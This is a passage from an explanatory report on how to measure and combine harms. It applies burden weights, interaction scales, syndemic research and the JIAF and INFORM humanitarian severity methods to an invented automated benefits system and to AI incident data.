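Part of the original finding has held up better than the total. In all seven studies that Browne and colleagues (2025) compare, most of the burden falls outside the worst-affected group, problem gamblers, who account for 15% to 37% of it. The studies aren't independent, since all but one come from the same group of researchers or use its weights. Low-risk gamblers account for 46% to 50% of the burden in the three studies that used raters' weights, but only 15% to 26% in the other four, so the claim that they bear half the burden depends on the method.

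This matters for the comparison between B and C. When researchers switched from raters to health scores, the weight for problem gamblers fell by 78%, but the weight for low-risk gamblers fell by 96%. If the agency's milder weight also shrank more, with w falling from 0.1 to 0.02 and v from 0.2 to 0.1, B's total would be 55 and C's 30, so C would be clearly preferable instead of nearly tied with B. An agency that can afford it should obtain weights by both methods and check whether the rankings agree.

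The Victorian researchers also had to avoid counting the same harm twice. Their 2025 report puts a price on gambling harm, with separate entries for lost money, broken relationships and lost work. The 73,170 years already included some of these harms, so the researchers kept only the 45.2% of the years' value that they linked to emotional and health harm. They then subtracted the cost of depression, which had its own entry. The benefits agency would also double-count if it used a published weight for homelessness that already reflected poverty and then added lost income.

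### Rights and dignity

A burden total measures how much worse people's lives are, and a violation of someone's rights may have little effect on that. Suppose B wrongly cuts off two people for nine months, one because of a typing error and the other because it treats her foreign surname as a sign of fraud. Each adds 0.075 person-years to the total, although only the second person has suffered discrimination. Someone who never finds out that an agency is secretly monitoring them might add nothing.

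Part of the problem is deciding what the weights should measure. Between 2004 and 2010, the Global Burden of Disease study's weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to 0.2 because the researchers had decided to measure health rather than wellbeing in general. An evaluator can choose to measure wellbeing and include humiliation in the descriptions that raters judge, as the gambling descriptions included damage to relationships.

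But any finite weight, however high, implies that enough small benefits to other people could make up for the discrimination, and many people believe that rights exist to rule out such a trade. The evaluator should therefore report a plain count of rights violations alongside the burden, since one violation may be enough to require action.

### Who bears the burden

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) show why adding up harm across people can mislead. They imagine two policies that both do one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The totals are equal, but most people would feel differently about a policy if its victims all came from one poor minority than if they were effectively random.

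Another proposal is to adjust each person's probability of harm before adding across people, to reflect how people think about risk. This wouldn't reliably protect a group that a policy singles out. People often exaggerate small probabilities, and a formula that gives those probabilities the same extra weight makes a small risk to everyone look worse than certain harm to one person.

Publishing the burden for each group is simpler. Suppose single parents are 10% of the 100,000 claimants and bear 62 of B's 155 person-years. They then lose 6.2 person-years per 1,000 claimants, while everyone else loses about 1.0. The overall figure of 1.55 would not show this difference. Splitting the burden by group requires no new weights, but it requires knowing each harmed person's group. Small groups will have wide margins of error.

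### Many mild harms and a few grave ones

Suppose a confusing automated phone menu annoys a million people throughout the year, at a weight of 0.0002. The total is 200 person-years, more than the 155 for system B. Some people would accept that the phone menu does more harm. Others think no amount of annoyance could outweigh 200 lost homes, and better data can't settle this disagreement.

The comparison is also impractical because nobody can measure such a small weight. In the 2022 Australian study, the standard error of the weight for low-risk gamblers was 0.006, thirty times as large as 0.0002. Across a million people, an error of that size amounts to 6,000 person-years. The evaluator could not tell whether the phone menu did more harm than B or almost none.

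One response is to ignore every weight below a minimum, such as 0.01. This removes the noise, but it also removes many standing conditions, which error counts already miss. It is usually better to keep the mild harms and show them separately:

| Who is harmed | People | Loss per person | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost income and a home because of B | 200 | 0.475 | 95 |
| Lost only income because of B | 800 | 0.075 | 60 |
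| Annoyed by the phone menu | 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 200, very uncertain |

Readers who think that grave harms should come first can see that the 200 people who lost their homes bear 61% of B's burden, and those who accept simple addition can add up the last column. The table also shows when a large total depends on a weight that nobody has measured.

### Burden estimates for AI

Nobody seems to have published an estimate, in weighted person-years, of the harm that AI systems do through their decisions or conversations. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that there were between 10,014 and 110,025 harms from US chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in 2025, but they don't give the durations or severity weights that a burden calculation would also need.

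If each of these harms lasted between a month and a year and had a weight between 0.05 and 0.5, the burden would very roughly be between 42 and 55,000 person-years, before counting any deaths. Uncertainty about the number of harms, their duration and their weight each widens the range by a factor of between 10 and 12, so better weights alone would still leave the highest estimate more than 100 times the lowest.

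An estimate for a single system is much more feasible, because an agency like the one using B can find the people it wrongly cut off and follow them until they have their income and a home again.

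## Measuring whether harms make each other worse

System B's burden of 155 weighted person-years comes from adding up lost income and lost homes as if neither affected the other. An evaluator who suspects that they compound should separate two questions. The first is whether some harms make another more likely, so that people who lose their benefits and also carry a fraud flag lose their homes unusually often. The second is whether living with two harms at once is worse than the sum of living with each alone. Eviction records can settle the first question, but for the second the evaluator needs ratings or health scores, as for any severity weight.

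### Eviction risks with one harm or both

Suppose the agency follows four groups of claimants and records how many in each group lose their homes. The figures are invented:

| | No fraud flag | False fraud flag |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits continue | 1% | 7% |
| Benefits wrongly cut | 3% | 21% |

A benefit cut adds two percentage points to the 1% risk that claimants face anyway, and a flag adds six. If the effects simply added up, people with both would have a risk of 1 + 2 + 6 = 9%. Their actual risk is 21%, so 12 points come from the combination. Epidemiologists call this *additive interaction* and calculate it as

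risk with both − risk with cut only − risk with flag only + risk with neither = 21 − 3 − 7 + 1 = 12 points.

The 1% goes back in at the end because both of the subtracted risks contain it.

System B applies both the cut and the flag to 1,000 people. Of these, 210 lose their homes, but 10 would have lost them anyway, which leaves the 200 in the running example. The cut alone accounts for 20 of them, the flag alone for 60 and the combination for 120. The earlier discussion of shared causes split the same 200 homes into 80, 50 and 70. Both splits are invented and fit the total, so the agency can't tell them apart by counting lost homes. It has to know what happens to people who suffer only one of the harms.

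An evaluator who has counted the 200 lost homes shouldn't add anything for this kind of interaction, because the count already includes the extra 120. But someone who forecast B's effects from one study of benefit cuts and another of fraud flags would miss the interaction, and would expect 80 lost homes instead of 200 and a burden of 107 instead of 155.

### Adding or multiplying

The same four risks also support the opposite conclusion. A benefit cut triples the risk of losing a home, and a flag multiplies it by seven. People with both have 21 times the risk of people with neither, which is three times seven, so there is no interaction on the *multiplicative* scale.

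Additive interaction doesn't prove that one cause changes how the other works. Suppose a tenant loses their home only if they fall behind on the rent and the landlord refuses to wait. Each normally has an independent 10% chance, so the risk of losing the home is 1%. A benefit cut raises the chance of falling behind to 30%, and a flag raises the chance that the landlord refuses to 70%. The cut alone would raise the risk to 3% and the flag alone to 7%, so adding the two increases to the original 1% gives 9%. The risk with both is actually 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, even though each affects only one of the two conditions. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives a similar example in which two causes act on separate stages of a disease.

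The additive scale does show how many people are harmed. Suppose the agency has enough staff to correct 100 wrongful cuts quickly. Choosing people without a flag would save two homes, and choosing people with one would save 14. A benefit cut triples the risk of eviction with or without a flag, but knowing only that would give the agency no reason to start with the flagged people. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) traces this argument back to the 1970s. If the consequences of a decision depend on the number of cases, the relevant interaction is the difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects. The definition of compounding harm uses the same scale. Here, both harms together cause 200 lost homes, compared with a total of 80 when the damage from each alone is added.

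Comparing ratios can even lead to helping the wrong group first. In real data that VanderWeele and Knol use, asbestos exposure raised the risk of lung cancer from 0.11% to 0.67% among non-smokers, about sixfold, and from 0.95% to 4.50% among smokers, less than fivefold. But the risk rose by 0.56 percentage points for non-smokers and 3.55 for smokers, so removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would prevent more cases of lung cancer.

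If both causes have any effect, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both, so a report of "an interaction" is nearly uninformative unless it names the scale. Most researchers test the multiplicative scale, probably because standard software does so automatically. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which only one reported an additive measure. They recommend reporting both scales and, where possible, all four risks, so that readers can do either calculation.

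### When the agency has only ratios

The agency may not know the four risks. It might start from the files of people who lost their homes and compare them with a sample of other claimants, which is much cheaper than following everybody. Such a study gives risks only relative to one another. The evaluator can still test for additive interaction with the *relative excess risk due to interaction*, or RERI. With RR for the risk in each group divided by the risk with neither harm,

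RERI = RR(both) − RR(cut only) − RR(flag only) + 1 = 21 − 3 − 7 + 1 = 12.

A positive result means the two harms together cause more evictions than the sum of their separate effects. The result matches the 12 percentage points only because the risk with neither harm is 1%. If that risk were 2% and the ratios stayed the same, the RERI would still be 12, but the combination would add 24 points. The RERI's sign is therefore informative on its own, but comparing its size between two cities could mislead if their baseline risks differ.

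If the comparison group includes only people who kept their homes, the study produces odds ratios, which exaggerate risk ratios when the outcome is common. In the example, the RERI would be about 17. Sampling the comparison group from all claimants, whether or not they later lose their homes, avoids the exaggeration.

### Finding people with only one of the harms

B cuts benefits and sends flags together, so people with just one of the harms are unusual. Perhaps a caseworker stopped the cut but forgot about the flag. Caseworkers probably step in more often for claimants with good paperwork and a helpful relative, and those claimants are less likely to lose their homes anyway. The 7% would then be too low for B's typical victims, and the interaction would look larger than it is.

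How much of this the agency has to correct depends on how it will use the answer. VanderWeele and Knol discuss a trial that randomly assigns homeless adults to a housing programme. The trial can show whether the programme helps people with part-time jobs more than others, but not whether finding someone a job would make the programme work better, because having a job may only be a sign of better mental health. Likewise, the agency can learn who suffers most from a wrongful cut if people with and without a cut are otherwise similar. To claim that abolishing the flag would save 180 of the 200 homes, it must also make sure that flagged and unflagged people are similar.

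If the groups are comparable in both respects, the risks also give a minimum number of people who lost their homes only because they suffered both harms. With the cut alone, 3% would lose their homes, and with the flag alone, 7% would, so people who would lose their homes from just one harm make up at most 10 of the 21 percentage points. At least 11%, or 110 of the 1,000, would have kept their homes if either harm had been absent. The minimum rises to 120 if neither harm ever protects anyone from eviction, which seems a safe assumption here.

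### The severity of having both

Severity needs a separate calculation. With weights of 0.1 for living without benefits and 0.2 for living without a home, adding gives 0.30 for a person who has neither. Burden-of-disease studies usually multiply what is left instead:

combined weight = 1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.28.

Under the formula, someone who has lost a fifth of their wellbeing has 0.8 left, and the other harm takes a tenth of that. The combined loss therefore stays below 1, while a sum can exceed it. In their 2020 paper on gambling, Browne and colleagues combine a weight of 0.57 for severe alcohol use disorder with 0.46 for problem gambling. Adding the weights gives 1.03, which is more than total loss, while the formula gives 0.77.

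For system B, the choice of rule changes only the harm counted for the 200 people who lose both income and home, and only while they are without both. The table uses the longest possible overlap, the full nine months, and an invented weight of 0.45, which raters might give to a description of someone with neither income nor a home.

| Rule for the joint weight | Joint weight | B's total burden |
|---|---|---|
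| Count only the worse harm | 0.20 | 140 |
| Multiply what is left | 0.28 | 152 |
| Add the weights | 0.30 | 155 |
| Ask raters about both together | 0.45 | 177.5 |

If people lose their homes only after the agency has restored their payments, the two harms do not overlap, so the total is 155 regardless of the joint weight.

None of the three formulas can give more than the sum, so an evaluator who uses them assumes that living with both harms is never worse than the two harms added together. *Accounting for multimorbidity can affect the estimation of the Burden of Disease*, which compares all three, acknowledges this limitation and assumes that it matters less for a whole population than for individuals. That is a poor assumption for a single system that inflicts the same pair of harms on the same 200 people, though it may be reasonable for a country in which hundreds of diseases coincide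 in many different pairs.

Two harms together can be worse or less bad than the sum of their separate effects, depending on what they take away. *The effect of comorbidity on health-related quality of life for injury patients* gives the example of a broken leg in someone whose foot on that leg has already been amputated, where adding the two harms overstates the loss. Browne and colleagues suggest that severe vision loss and profound deafness together may be at least as bad as their sum, presumably because people who lose one sense rely on the other. Losing both money and housing seems closer to this second case, since people with money can pay for a room and people with a home can get by on less money.

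Flanagan, McIntosh and colleagues (2006), in *Deriving utility scores for co-morbid conditions*, tested the multiplying rule on Canadian health survey data. Browne and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the rule is reasonably robust when nothing better is available. This makes it a fair default for chronic illnesses, but there is no comparable test for eviction.

*Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that most studies that correct for overlap also assume that conditions occur independently, which would cause a larger error here. Among B's 100,000 claimants, 1% wrongly lose benefits and 0.2% lose their homes as a result of B. If these harms were independent, only two people would suffer both, so the correction would apply to two people instead of 200. The agency can avoid this error by recording harms person by person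 instead of keeping a separate total for each harm.

The direct way to get a joint weight is to have raters judge descriptions of people with both harms. Researchers can also fit a model to health scores with a term for the combination, as a study cited by Browne and colleagues did for 19 mental and physical disorders. Both methods cost money, and the agency doesn't need a joint weight to reject B in favour of A, whose burden is 4. But the weight matters when comparing B with system C, which has ten times as many errors and quick corrections. C's burden is 150, almost the same as B's under the standard rule but well below 177.5.

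### Syndemics

Public health researchers have studied compounding for about 30 years. They use the term *syndemic* for epidemics that cluster in a population and worsen each other. *An Update on Syndemics* (Bulled and Singer, 2025) sets out the theory's three tenets: diseases cluster, they interact so that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and harmful social conditions drive the clustering. For example, untreated syphilis makes it easier to catch and pass on HIV, and genital ulcers take longer to heal in patients who have HIV. The theory would also suit system B, because that system's harms fall on people who were already short of money.

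Syndemic research is weakest at testing whether conditions interact. In their review, *Syndemics of psychosocial problems and HIV risk*, Tsai and Burns found studies that wrote of "synergy" or "interaction" although their statistical models didn't test for it. Bulled and Singer themselves say that the dominant method is still the sum score, in which researchers count each person's conditions and check whether people with more of them are worse off. People with more conditions would be worse off even if the conditions didn't interact. For example, if the risk of eviction were 1% with neither of two harms, 3% with only the first, 7% with only the second and 9% with both, the average risk would rise from 1% with no harms to 5% with one and 9% with both, even though the two effects simply add together.

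The same problem affects a study of the 1918 influenza pandemic in Malta, which found that people with both influenza and tuberculosis were more likely to die than people with only one. Bulled and Singer accept that this finding shows only accumulated risk. *Social Determinants of the Diabetes–Depression Dyad Within a Syndemic Framework* reviewed 35 more recent publications on diabetes and depression. Only 12 used or planned statistical methods, and the review had to separate those that tested interaction from those that only adjusted for social factors.

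Bulled and Singer reply that diseases interact whether or not anyone can measure it, and that researchers can establish this by combining laboratory findings, clinical trials and patients' accounts. They add that current statistical tools can handle only two conditions at a time, but VanderWeele and Knol had already listed methods for three or more causes. The rest of the reply is reasonable where biologists know the mechanism. But no data could count against the theory if a positive result supports it and a null result means the sample was too small. When a study of people who inject drugs found no interaction between hepatitis C and serious bacterial infections, Bulled and Singer attributed this to the small sample. They may be right, and the null result also calls for caution because the study tested only the multiplicative scale, on which even the eviction example shows no interaction.

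Some researchers do use the right test, which looks for additive interaction. *Syndemic conditions and quality of life in the PISCIS Cohort* applied it to people living with HIV in Catalonia and the Balearic Islands. It found additive interaction for worse mental health between some pairs of factors, such as income and perceived stigma, but not between most pairs. The evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The study examined at least eight factors and two outcomes, which makes 56 possible tests. Chance alone would produce about three apparent interactions, half of them negative. The study reported five, all positive, but the confidence intervals for several of them came close to zero.

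AI evaluators can borrow the theory's approach of looking for clusters of harm and their social causes. They should also study how one harm makes another worse. For example, interviews with 20 evicted tenants might show that landlords who saw a flag refused the payment plans they usually offer. That would make compounding credible before there was enough data for a statistical test.

### Combined identity categories in AI incidents

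The AI incident records contain nothing comparable to the four-group eviction table, but one study looks at combinations of victims' characteristics. *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) analysed 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database. A language model identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identity categories with 98% accuracy. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. The researchers found harm amplified up to three times for some combinations: adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites.

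This helps in choosing which groups to check. An agency that tested B separately for young people and for women could miss a problem that mainly affects young women. Many assessments cover no combination beyond race and gender.

The study can't establish that these groups face three times the risk, because the figure describes only how often combinations appear among recorded victims, and the archive doesn't include the population needed to calculate a rate. Journalists' choices about what to cover could produce the same pattern. The political elites on the list are a reason to suspect this, since a deepfake of a minister is far more likely to make the news than one of a clerk.

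Researchers can legitimately study interaction using only cases. If two characteristics are unrelated in the population, a link between them among the victims indicates multiplicative interaction. VanderWeele and Knol warn that the result can be badly biased if the characteristics are related, as class and skin colour are in many countries. Even when the method is valid, it does not measure additive interaction. In the eviction example, it would find no link between cuts and flags among the people who lost their homes, although 12 of the 21 points come from the combination.

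Identity categories also describe who suffers a harm, not whether one harm makes another worse. For example, adolescent girls could be the targets of deepfakes three times as often as others, even if each deepfake did them no more damage than it would do to anyone else.

Studies of harms that occur together have a similar limit. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that harm to a child's dignity or social identity most often appeared alongside toxic or demeaning representation of a whole population. These two categories may describe the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) used the Jaccard index to measure how often groups of victims appear together. The index divides the number of incidents involving both groups by the number involving at least one of them. A high value helps an evaluator choose pairs to study, but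 the index doesn't measure how much worse off anyone is.

Fairness tests on AI systems raise the same issue. Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, ask whether measures that compare combined groups detect discrimination that is more than additive. A gap between groups isn't enough to show it. Suppose B wrongly cuts off 1% of claimants who are neither single parents nor have foreign surnames, 2% of those with either trait alone, and 3% of those with both. The combined group fares worst and deserves attention, but its increase of two percentage points is the sum of the one-point increases for each trait, so there is no additive interaction.

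### How many people the test needs

In a study with four equal groups, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, because the evaluator can't pool the groups. With about 150 people per group, or 600 in all, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level. If the risk with both harms were 12% instead of 21%, the interaction would be three points and the study would need about 7,300 people.

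The smallest group usually limits how precise the estimate can be. Suppose the agency has records on 1,000 people with both harms and 99,000 with neither, but only 200 with just a cut and 50 with just a flag. Its estimate would be 12 points, with a 95% range of roughly 4 to 20, and about four fifths of the variance would come from the 50 people with just a flag. Finding another 50 people with just a flag would narrow the range more than following thousands more claimants with neither harm.

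Combinations also multiply quickly. Ten harms form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Sorting the 1,513 subjects in the incident study into three classes on each of five characteristics would give 243 combinations, with an average of about six people in each. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that estimates for such small groups are close to meaningless unless they account for statistical uncertainty, and proposes hypothesis tests instead of comparing the raw figures. So the evaluator should choose a few pairs in advance, ideally where someone has described a plausible mechanism, and treat any other finding as a hypothesis to test in the next study.

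Many agencies will never have 150 people whose only harm is a false flag. They can still report the burden for a range of joint weights, here from 152 to 177.5, or grade overlapping harms by a fixed rule, as humanitarian agencies do with overlapping needs.

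## Rating overlapping needs with humanitarian assessment methods

Aid agencies often have to rate a crisis without severity weights, follow-up interviews or reliable records of who has lost what. They usually grade each kind of need on a short scale and combine the grades by a rule fixed in advance. The standard version of this method is the Joint and Intersectoral Analysis Framework, or JIAF 2.0. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), a forum of UN agencies and other aid organisations, endorsed it in 2023, and the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, coordinates the work. The rules come from IASC's *JIAF 2.0 Technical Manual* (2023), and a later edition covers the 2025 planning cycle.

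### People in need and the five phases

JIAF counts people as *in need* if a crisis threatens or disrupts their safety, rights, dignity, living conditions or livelihood, and they can't return to normal in good time with their usual means and the services they can reach. People who already receive aid still count if they need it to continue. If they were left out, successful food deliveries would make it look as if people no longer needed food aid.

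Specialists in each *sector*, such as food, health, shelter or education, estimate how many people are in need in each district and grade the severity from 1 (minor or no needs) to 5 (collapse). The manual lists eight sectors. The preliminary overall phase depends on how many of them have reached each level:

| Overall phase | Sectors required | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Fewer than four at phase 2 or worse | Below 0.5 |
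| 2 Stressed | At least four at phase 2 or worse | Below 0.5 |
| 3 Severe | At least four at phase 3 or worse | 0.5 to 0.99 |
| 4 Extreme | At least four at phase 4 or worse | 1 to 1.99 |
| 5 Catastrophic | At least two at phase 5 and two others at phase 4 or worse | 2 or more |

Phase 5 is an exception to the four-sector rule because a district would otherwise need four collapsed sectors to qualify. The rule can still give odd results. A district with sector grades of 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 has a preliminary phase of 3, despite its three collapsed sectors, because no fourth sector is at phase 4 or worse.

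IASC therefore treats the result as a first guess. While developing the framework, its partners found a strong correlation between the number of overlapping needs and the severity of the crisis as a whole, but in some places many needs overlapped without the outcomes one would expect. Analysts compare the preliminary phase with five kinds of outcome: deaths, acute malnutrition, epidemics, desperate ways of coping (such as selling the last productive assets) and human rights violations. The death rates in the table are part of this check. A district gets a flag, which forces a review, in any of these cases:

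- Any sector is at phase 5.
- One outcome is two phases away from the preliminary phase.
- Two or more outcomes are one phase away.
- More than four sectors are at phase 4 and the preliminary phase is also 4.

The district with three collapsed sectors would be flagged automatically. So would a district at preliminary phase 3 with 1.5 deaths per 10,000 people per day and acute malnutrition in 20% of young children, because both figures fall in phase 4. Analysts can also add a flag by hand. In the review, the agencies discuss all the evidence, including indirect signs such as a sudden rise in visits to nutrition clinics, and agree on the phase that fits best.

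### Counting people with several needs only once

The sector totals can't simply be added, because a hungry person may also be ill. JIAF uses what it calls the Mosaic Method, which takes the largest sector figure in each district and adds these up. Suppose a country has two districts and two sectors:

| | Food | Health | Sum | Larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 40,000 | 25,000 | 65,000 | 40,000 |
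| District 2 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Country | 50,000 | 55,000 | 105,000 | 70,000 |

The sum of 105,000 is right only if nobody has both needs. The Mosaic figure of 70,000 is the lowest possible total if the sector figures are correct, and it is right only if everyone who needs health care in District 1 also needs food and everyone who needs food in District 2 also needs health care. If each district had 100,000 people and the two needs were independent, the total would be 55,000 + 37,000 = 92,000.

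The estimate also depends on the size of the districts. Taking the larger figure for the whole country would give 55,000, which is certainly too low. The method can miss fewer people when the units are smaller, and it would miss nobody if each person had a separate record.

The method can also overestimate, because the largest of several uncertain estimates is often too large. JIAF has separate flags to catch this. By default, a district needs a review if its highest sector figure differs from the next highest by 30%, if the total exceeds 90% of the affected population, or if the total has changed by 100% since last year. Countries may adjust these thresholds. Both districts in the example would get a flag for the gap between food and health.

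The sector with the highest figure then has to justify it to the other agencies. If they reject the explanation, they can use the second-highest figure instead. Disputes they can't settle go to a helpdesk and finally to the country's humanitarian coordinator. In the example, using the second-highest figure in both districts would reduce the total from 70,000 to 35,000. The published number of people in need is therefore partly negotiated. Negotiation lets people who know the district correct a bad estimate, but it also favors agencies that argue well. Readers can judge the result only if the report includes the original figures and the reasons for each change.

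### The INFORM Severity Index

JIAF gives each district or population group a phase, but it doesn't calculate one for a whole country. The INFORM Severity Index does produce scores for countries as well as for individual crises. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre designs the method, and the analysis organisation ACAPS collects the data and publishes new scores every month. The index is a *composite score*, meaning a single number calculated from many indicators. Poljanšek, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *INFORM Severity Index*, describe its three dimensions:

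| Dimension | What it covers | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of the crisis | Area and people affected, displacement, deaths | 23% |
| Conditions of people affected | Number of people in need and how severe their conditions are | 47% |
| Complexity of the crisis | Violence, weak rule of law, obstacles to delivering aid | 30% |

The index first combines impact and conditions, with conditions counting twice as much. This result then makes up 70% of the score and complexity 30%.

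The way of averaging matters as much as the weights. Suppose a crisis scores 1 on one indicator and 5 on another, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ordinary average is 3. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, is only about 2.2, so a good score largely hides a terrible one. The index's designers wanted the opposite effect and describe a way to get it:

1. Reverse the scale by subtracting each score from 6, which turns 1 and 5 into 5 and 1.
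2. Take the geometric mean, √(5 × 1) ≈ 2.24.
3. Reverse it back, 6 − 2.24 ≈ 3.8.

The result is now closer to the worse score. The index uses a scale from 0 to 5, so it also has to shift the scores away from zero before multiplying them, which gives a result of about 3.7.

It is less clear where the index uses this reversal. Poljanšek and colleagues present it as the way the index uses geometric means in general. The index uses these means to combine the two halves of the complexity dimension, to combine several parts of the impact dimension, and to combine impact with conditions. It uses an arithmetic mean for the two halves of the conditions dimension. But Poljanšek and colleagues also say the total must be zero if either impact or conditions is zero, and attribute this to the geometric mean that combines them. That property holds for an ordinary geometric mean but not for a reversed one.

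The difference can change a crisis's category. A crisis that scores 1 for impact, 5 for conditions and 3 for complexity gets about 2.9 ("medium") in the ordinary version and about 3.9 ("high") in the reversed version. Anyone who builds a similar score for AI harms should publish a worked example so that others can tell which calculation the score uses.

A statistical audit in the same document supports this. The auditors recalculated the scores of 154 crises 4,000 times, varying the weights by up to 20% and switching between two ways of combining the dimensions. About 97% of the crises stayed in the same category. Switching between ways of combining the dimensions accounted for 87% of the remaining variation, and the weights had little effect. But the listed alternatives did not include replacing a reversed mean with an ordinary one, so we can't tell from the audit how much that choice matters.

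Cut-offs in the index can also hide people. Half of the conditions dimension depends on the worst level that at least 5% of people in the affected area have reached or passed. If just under 5% are at level 3 and everyone else is at level 1, the score is 1, the same as if nobody were in need. Poljanšek and colleagues propose averaging the levels of the worst-off 5% instead, which would give 2.96 in such a case. In a test on real crises, this method changed more than half of the scores for this part of the index and raised the average by 12%.

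### Criticisms and the funding cuts

The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) is a JIAF partner but also criticises it. NRC's briefing note *A common approach to understanding needs across crisis-affected populations* (2025) calls the process "untenably heavy", even for a relatively well-resourced system. IASC had expected four to six days of joint meetings, on top of each sector's own analysis. NRC also objects that aid agencies assess refugees with different methods from those they use for everyone else, which makes it hard to tell whose needs are worst. It still wants to extend a lighter JIAF to refugees, so it objects to the workload and the gaps in coverage, not to common phases.

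A deeper limitation is that JIAF rates places, and people in one district can be in very different conditions. IASC acknowledges that it ran out of time to develop a way to divide the population among the phases. The INFORM index needs the number of people at each level and had relied on JIAF's predecessor for it in 24 countries. ACAPS therefore had to improvise in April 2024. Depending on the country, it took the split from another source, reused the previous year's percentages, or assigned everyone in need in a district to the district's phase. ACAPS knew this last assumption was false and marked the resulting data as unreliable.

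The INFORM index often has the least reliable data on very severe crises, because fighting and blocked roads also stop surveys. The index publishes a reliability score to warn users, but the score measures the age of data from the day somebody entered them, so re-entering an old figure makes it look fresh. Poljanšek and colleagues report this fault themselves and call for a correction. They also warn that the index deliberately counts refugees in both the country they left and the country they reached, so adding up figures across crises can count the same person twice.

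Both tools come with a warning against using them to rank needs or crises, but funding depends on the results. The European Commission and Sweden's aid agency use INFORM data to allocate humanitarian budgets, and the index makes up a third of a risk index that the UN's emergency fund consults. Agencies and governments therefore have a reason to care which figure the negotiation produces.

The funding cuts of 2025 left the humanitarian system with less staff time and money at every level, according to NRC, which suggests different procedures depending on how much data a country has. Where a good food survey exists, for example, it could stand in for needs in general. In countries with little data and few aid organisations, agencies would report only the number of refugees, and NRC accepts that these crises would probably get less money as a result. Poljanšek and colleagues say that the cuts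 make it more important to know which data are weak. Neither document estimates how many assessments the cuts have stopped, but a place that loses its surveys may seem to have fewer needs and then lose more of its funding.

### Grading the people harmed by system B

The benefits agency could use the same approach to grade the harm from system B's wrongful benefit cuts and false fraud flags. It might choose income, housing, credit and health as its sectors. JIAF lets analysts rate population groups as well as districts, so the agency can rate the 200 people who lost their homes separately from the 800 who didn't.

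An assessment should describe the phases before it grades anyone. For housing, phase 1 might be a secure home, phase 2 one late rent payment, phase 3 several months of arrears, phase 4 an eviction notice and phase 5 no home. The income descriptions should include how long benefits stop. The table uses invented grades and includes system A, which corrects its errors in two weeks.

| Group | Income | Housing | Credit | Health | Phase if four sectors must agree | Phase if two must agree |
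|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, lost their homes (200) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2, with a flag | 5 |
| B, kept their homes (800) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A (1,000) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

JIAF's rule that four sectors must agree works badly when there are only four sectors, because the mildest harm then sets the overall phase. People without a home or an income would be rated only "stressed". The flag for any sector at phase 5 would identify the 200 people who lost their homes, but not the other 800. JIAF requires half of its eight sectors to agree, so the closest equivalent is two out of four, with an overall phase 5 requiring one sector at phase 5 and another at phase 4 or worse. This version separates all three groups.

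The result still depends on how the agency defines the sectors. If it split credit into bank loans and phone contracts, a single false flag could put both at phase 4 and satisfy the two-sector rule. Each sector should therefore cover a different kind of loss. The rule also only counts harms that occur together, and can't show whether one makes another worse. IASC's partners checked the rule against outcomes in humanitarian crises, but nobody has checked it against outcomes for benefit claimants.

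Counting people is easier here than in a district, because the agency has a record for each claimant. Even with only sector totals, taking the largest would work well. Every claimant B harms has lost income, so the income total of 1,000 already includes the claimants who lost their homes. That total would miss children who lost their home when a parent did, unless the agency recorded whole households.

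One of JIAF's shortcuts, however, would hide unequal harm from the agency. When analysts lack data on a social group, they may multiply the total number in need by the group's share of the population. If 10% of claimants are single parents, this would put 100 of them among the 1,000 people harmed, whatever the true number, because the shortcut assumes that every group faces the same risk.

A phase also describes severity at only one point in time. If the agency grades the same people every month, it can count the months they spend in each phase. B's victims would spend 9,000 person-months in phase 4 for income, and those who lost their homes would spend 4,800 in phase 5 for housing if they took two years to find another. A's victims would spend about 500 person-months in phase 2 for income and none in any worse phase. The agency can calculate these figures without severity weights, but it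 can't add them together because phases are only ranks. It can still use them to choose A over B and to decide whom to help first. It would need weights to compare B with a system that causes many milder harms.

### Severity indices built from AI incidents

Researchers have also proposed severity scores specifically for AI. *AI Harmonics*, by Vei, Giudici and colleagues, uses 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation records the type of harm and which of nine groups were affected, such as users, workers and vulnerable groups. The method ranks these groups by severity, then gives each type of harm a score from 0 to 1. The score is higher if more of the recorded victims belong to high-ranking groups. Political and physical harms scored highest.

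The researchers chose ranks because annotators can often agree that one harm is worse than another without agreeing by how much. That is sensible, but they assign severity to each group rather than to what happened to it, so a minor annoyance to someone in a high-ranking group counts for more than a death in a low-ranking one.

The paper describes the score as a measure of concentration and calculates it as the area under a curve. If straight lines join the curve's points, the area comes to

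score = (average rank of the victims' groups − 0.5) ÷ number of groups.

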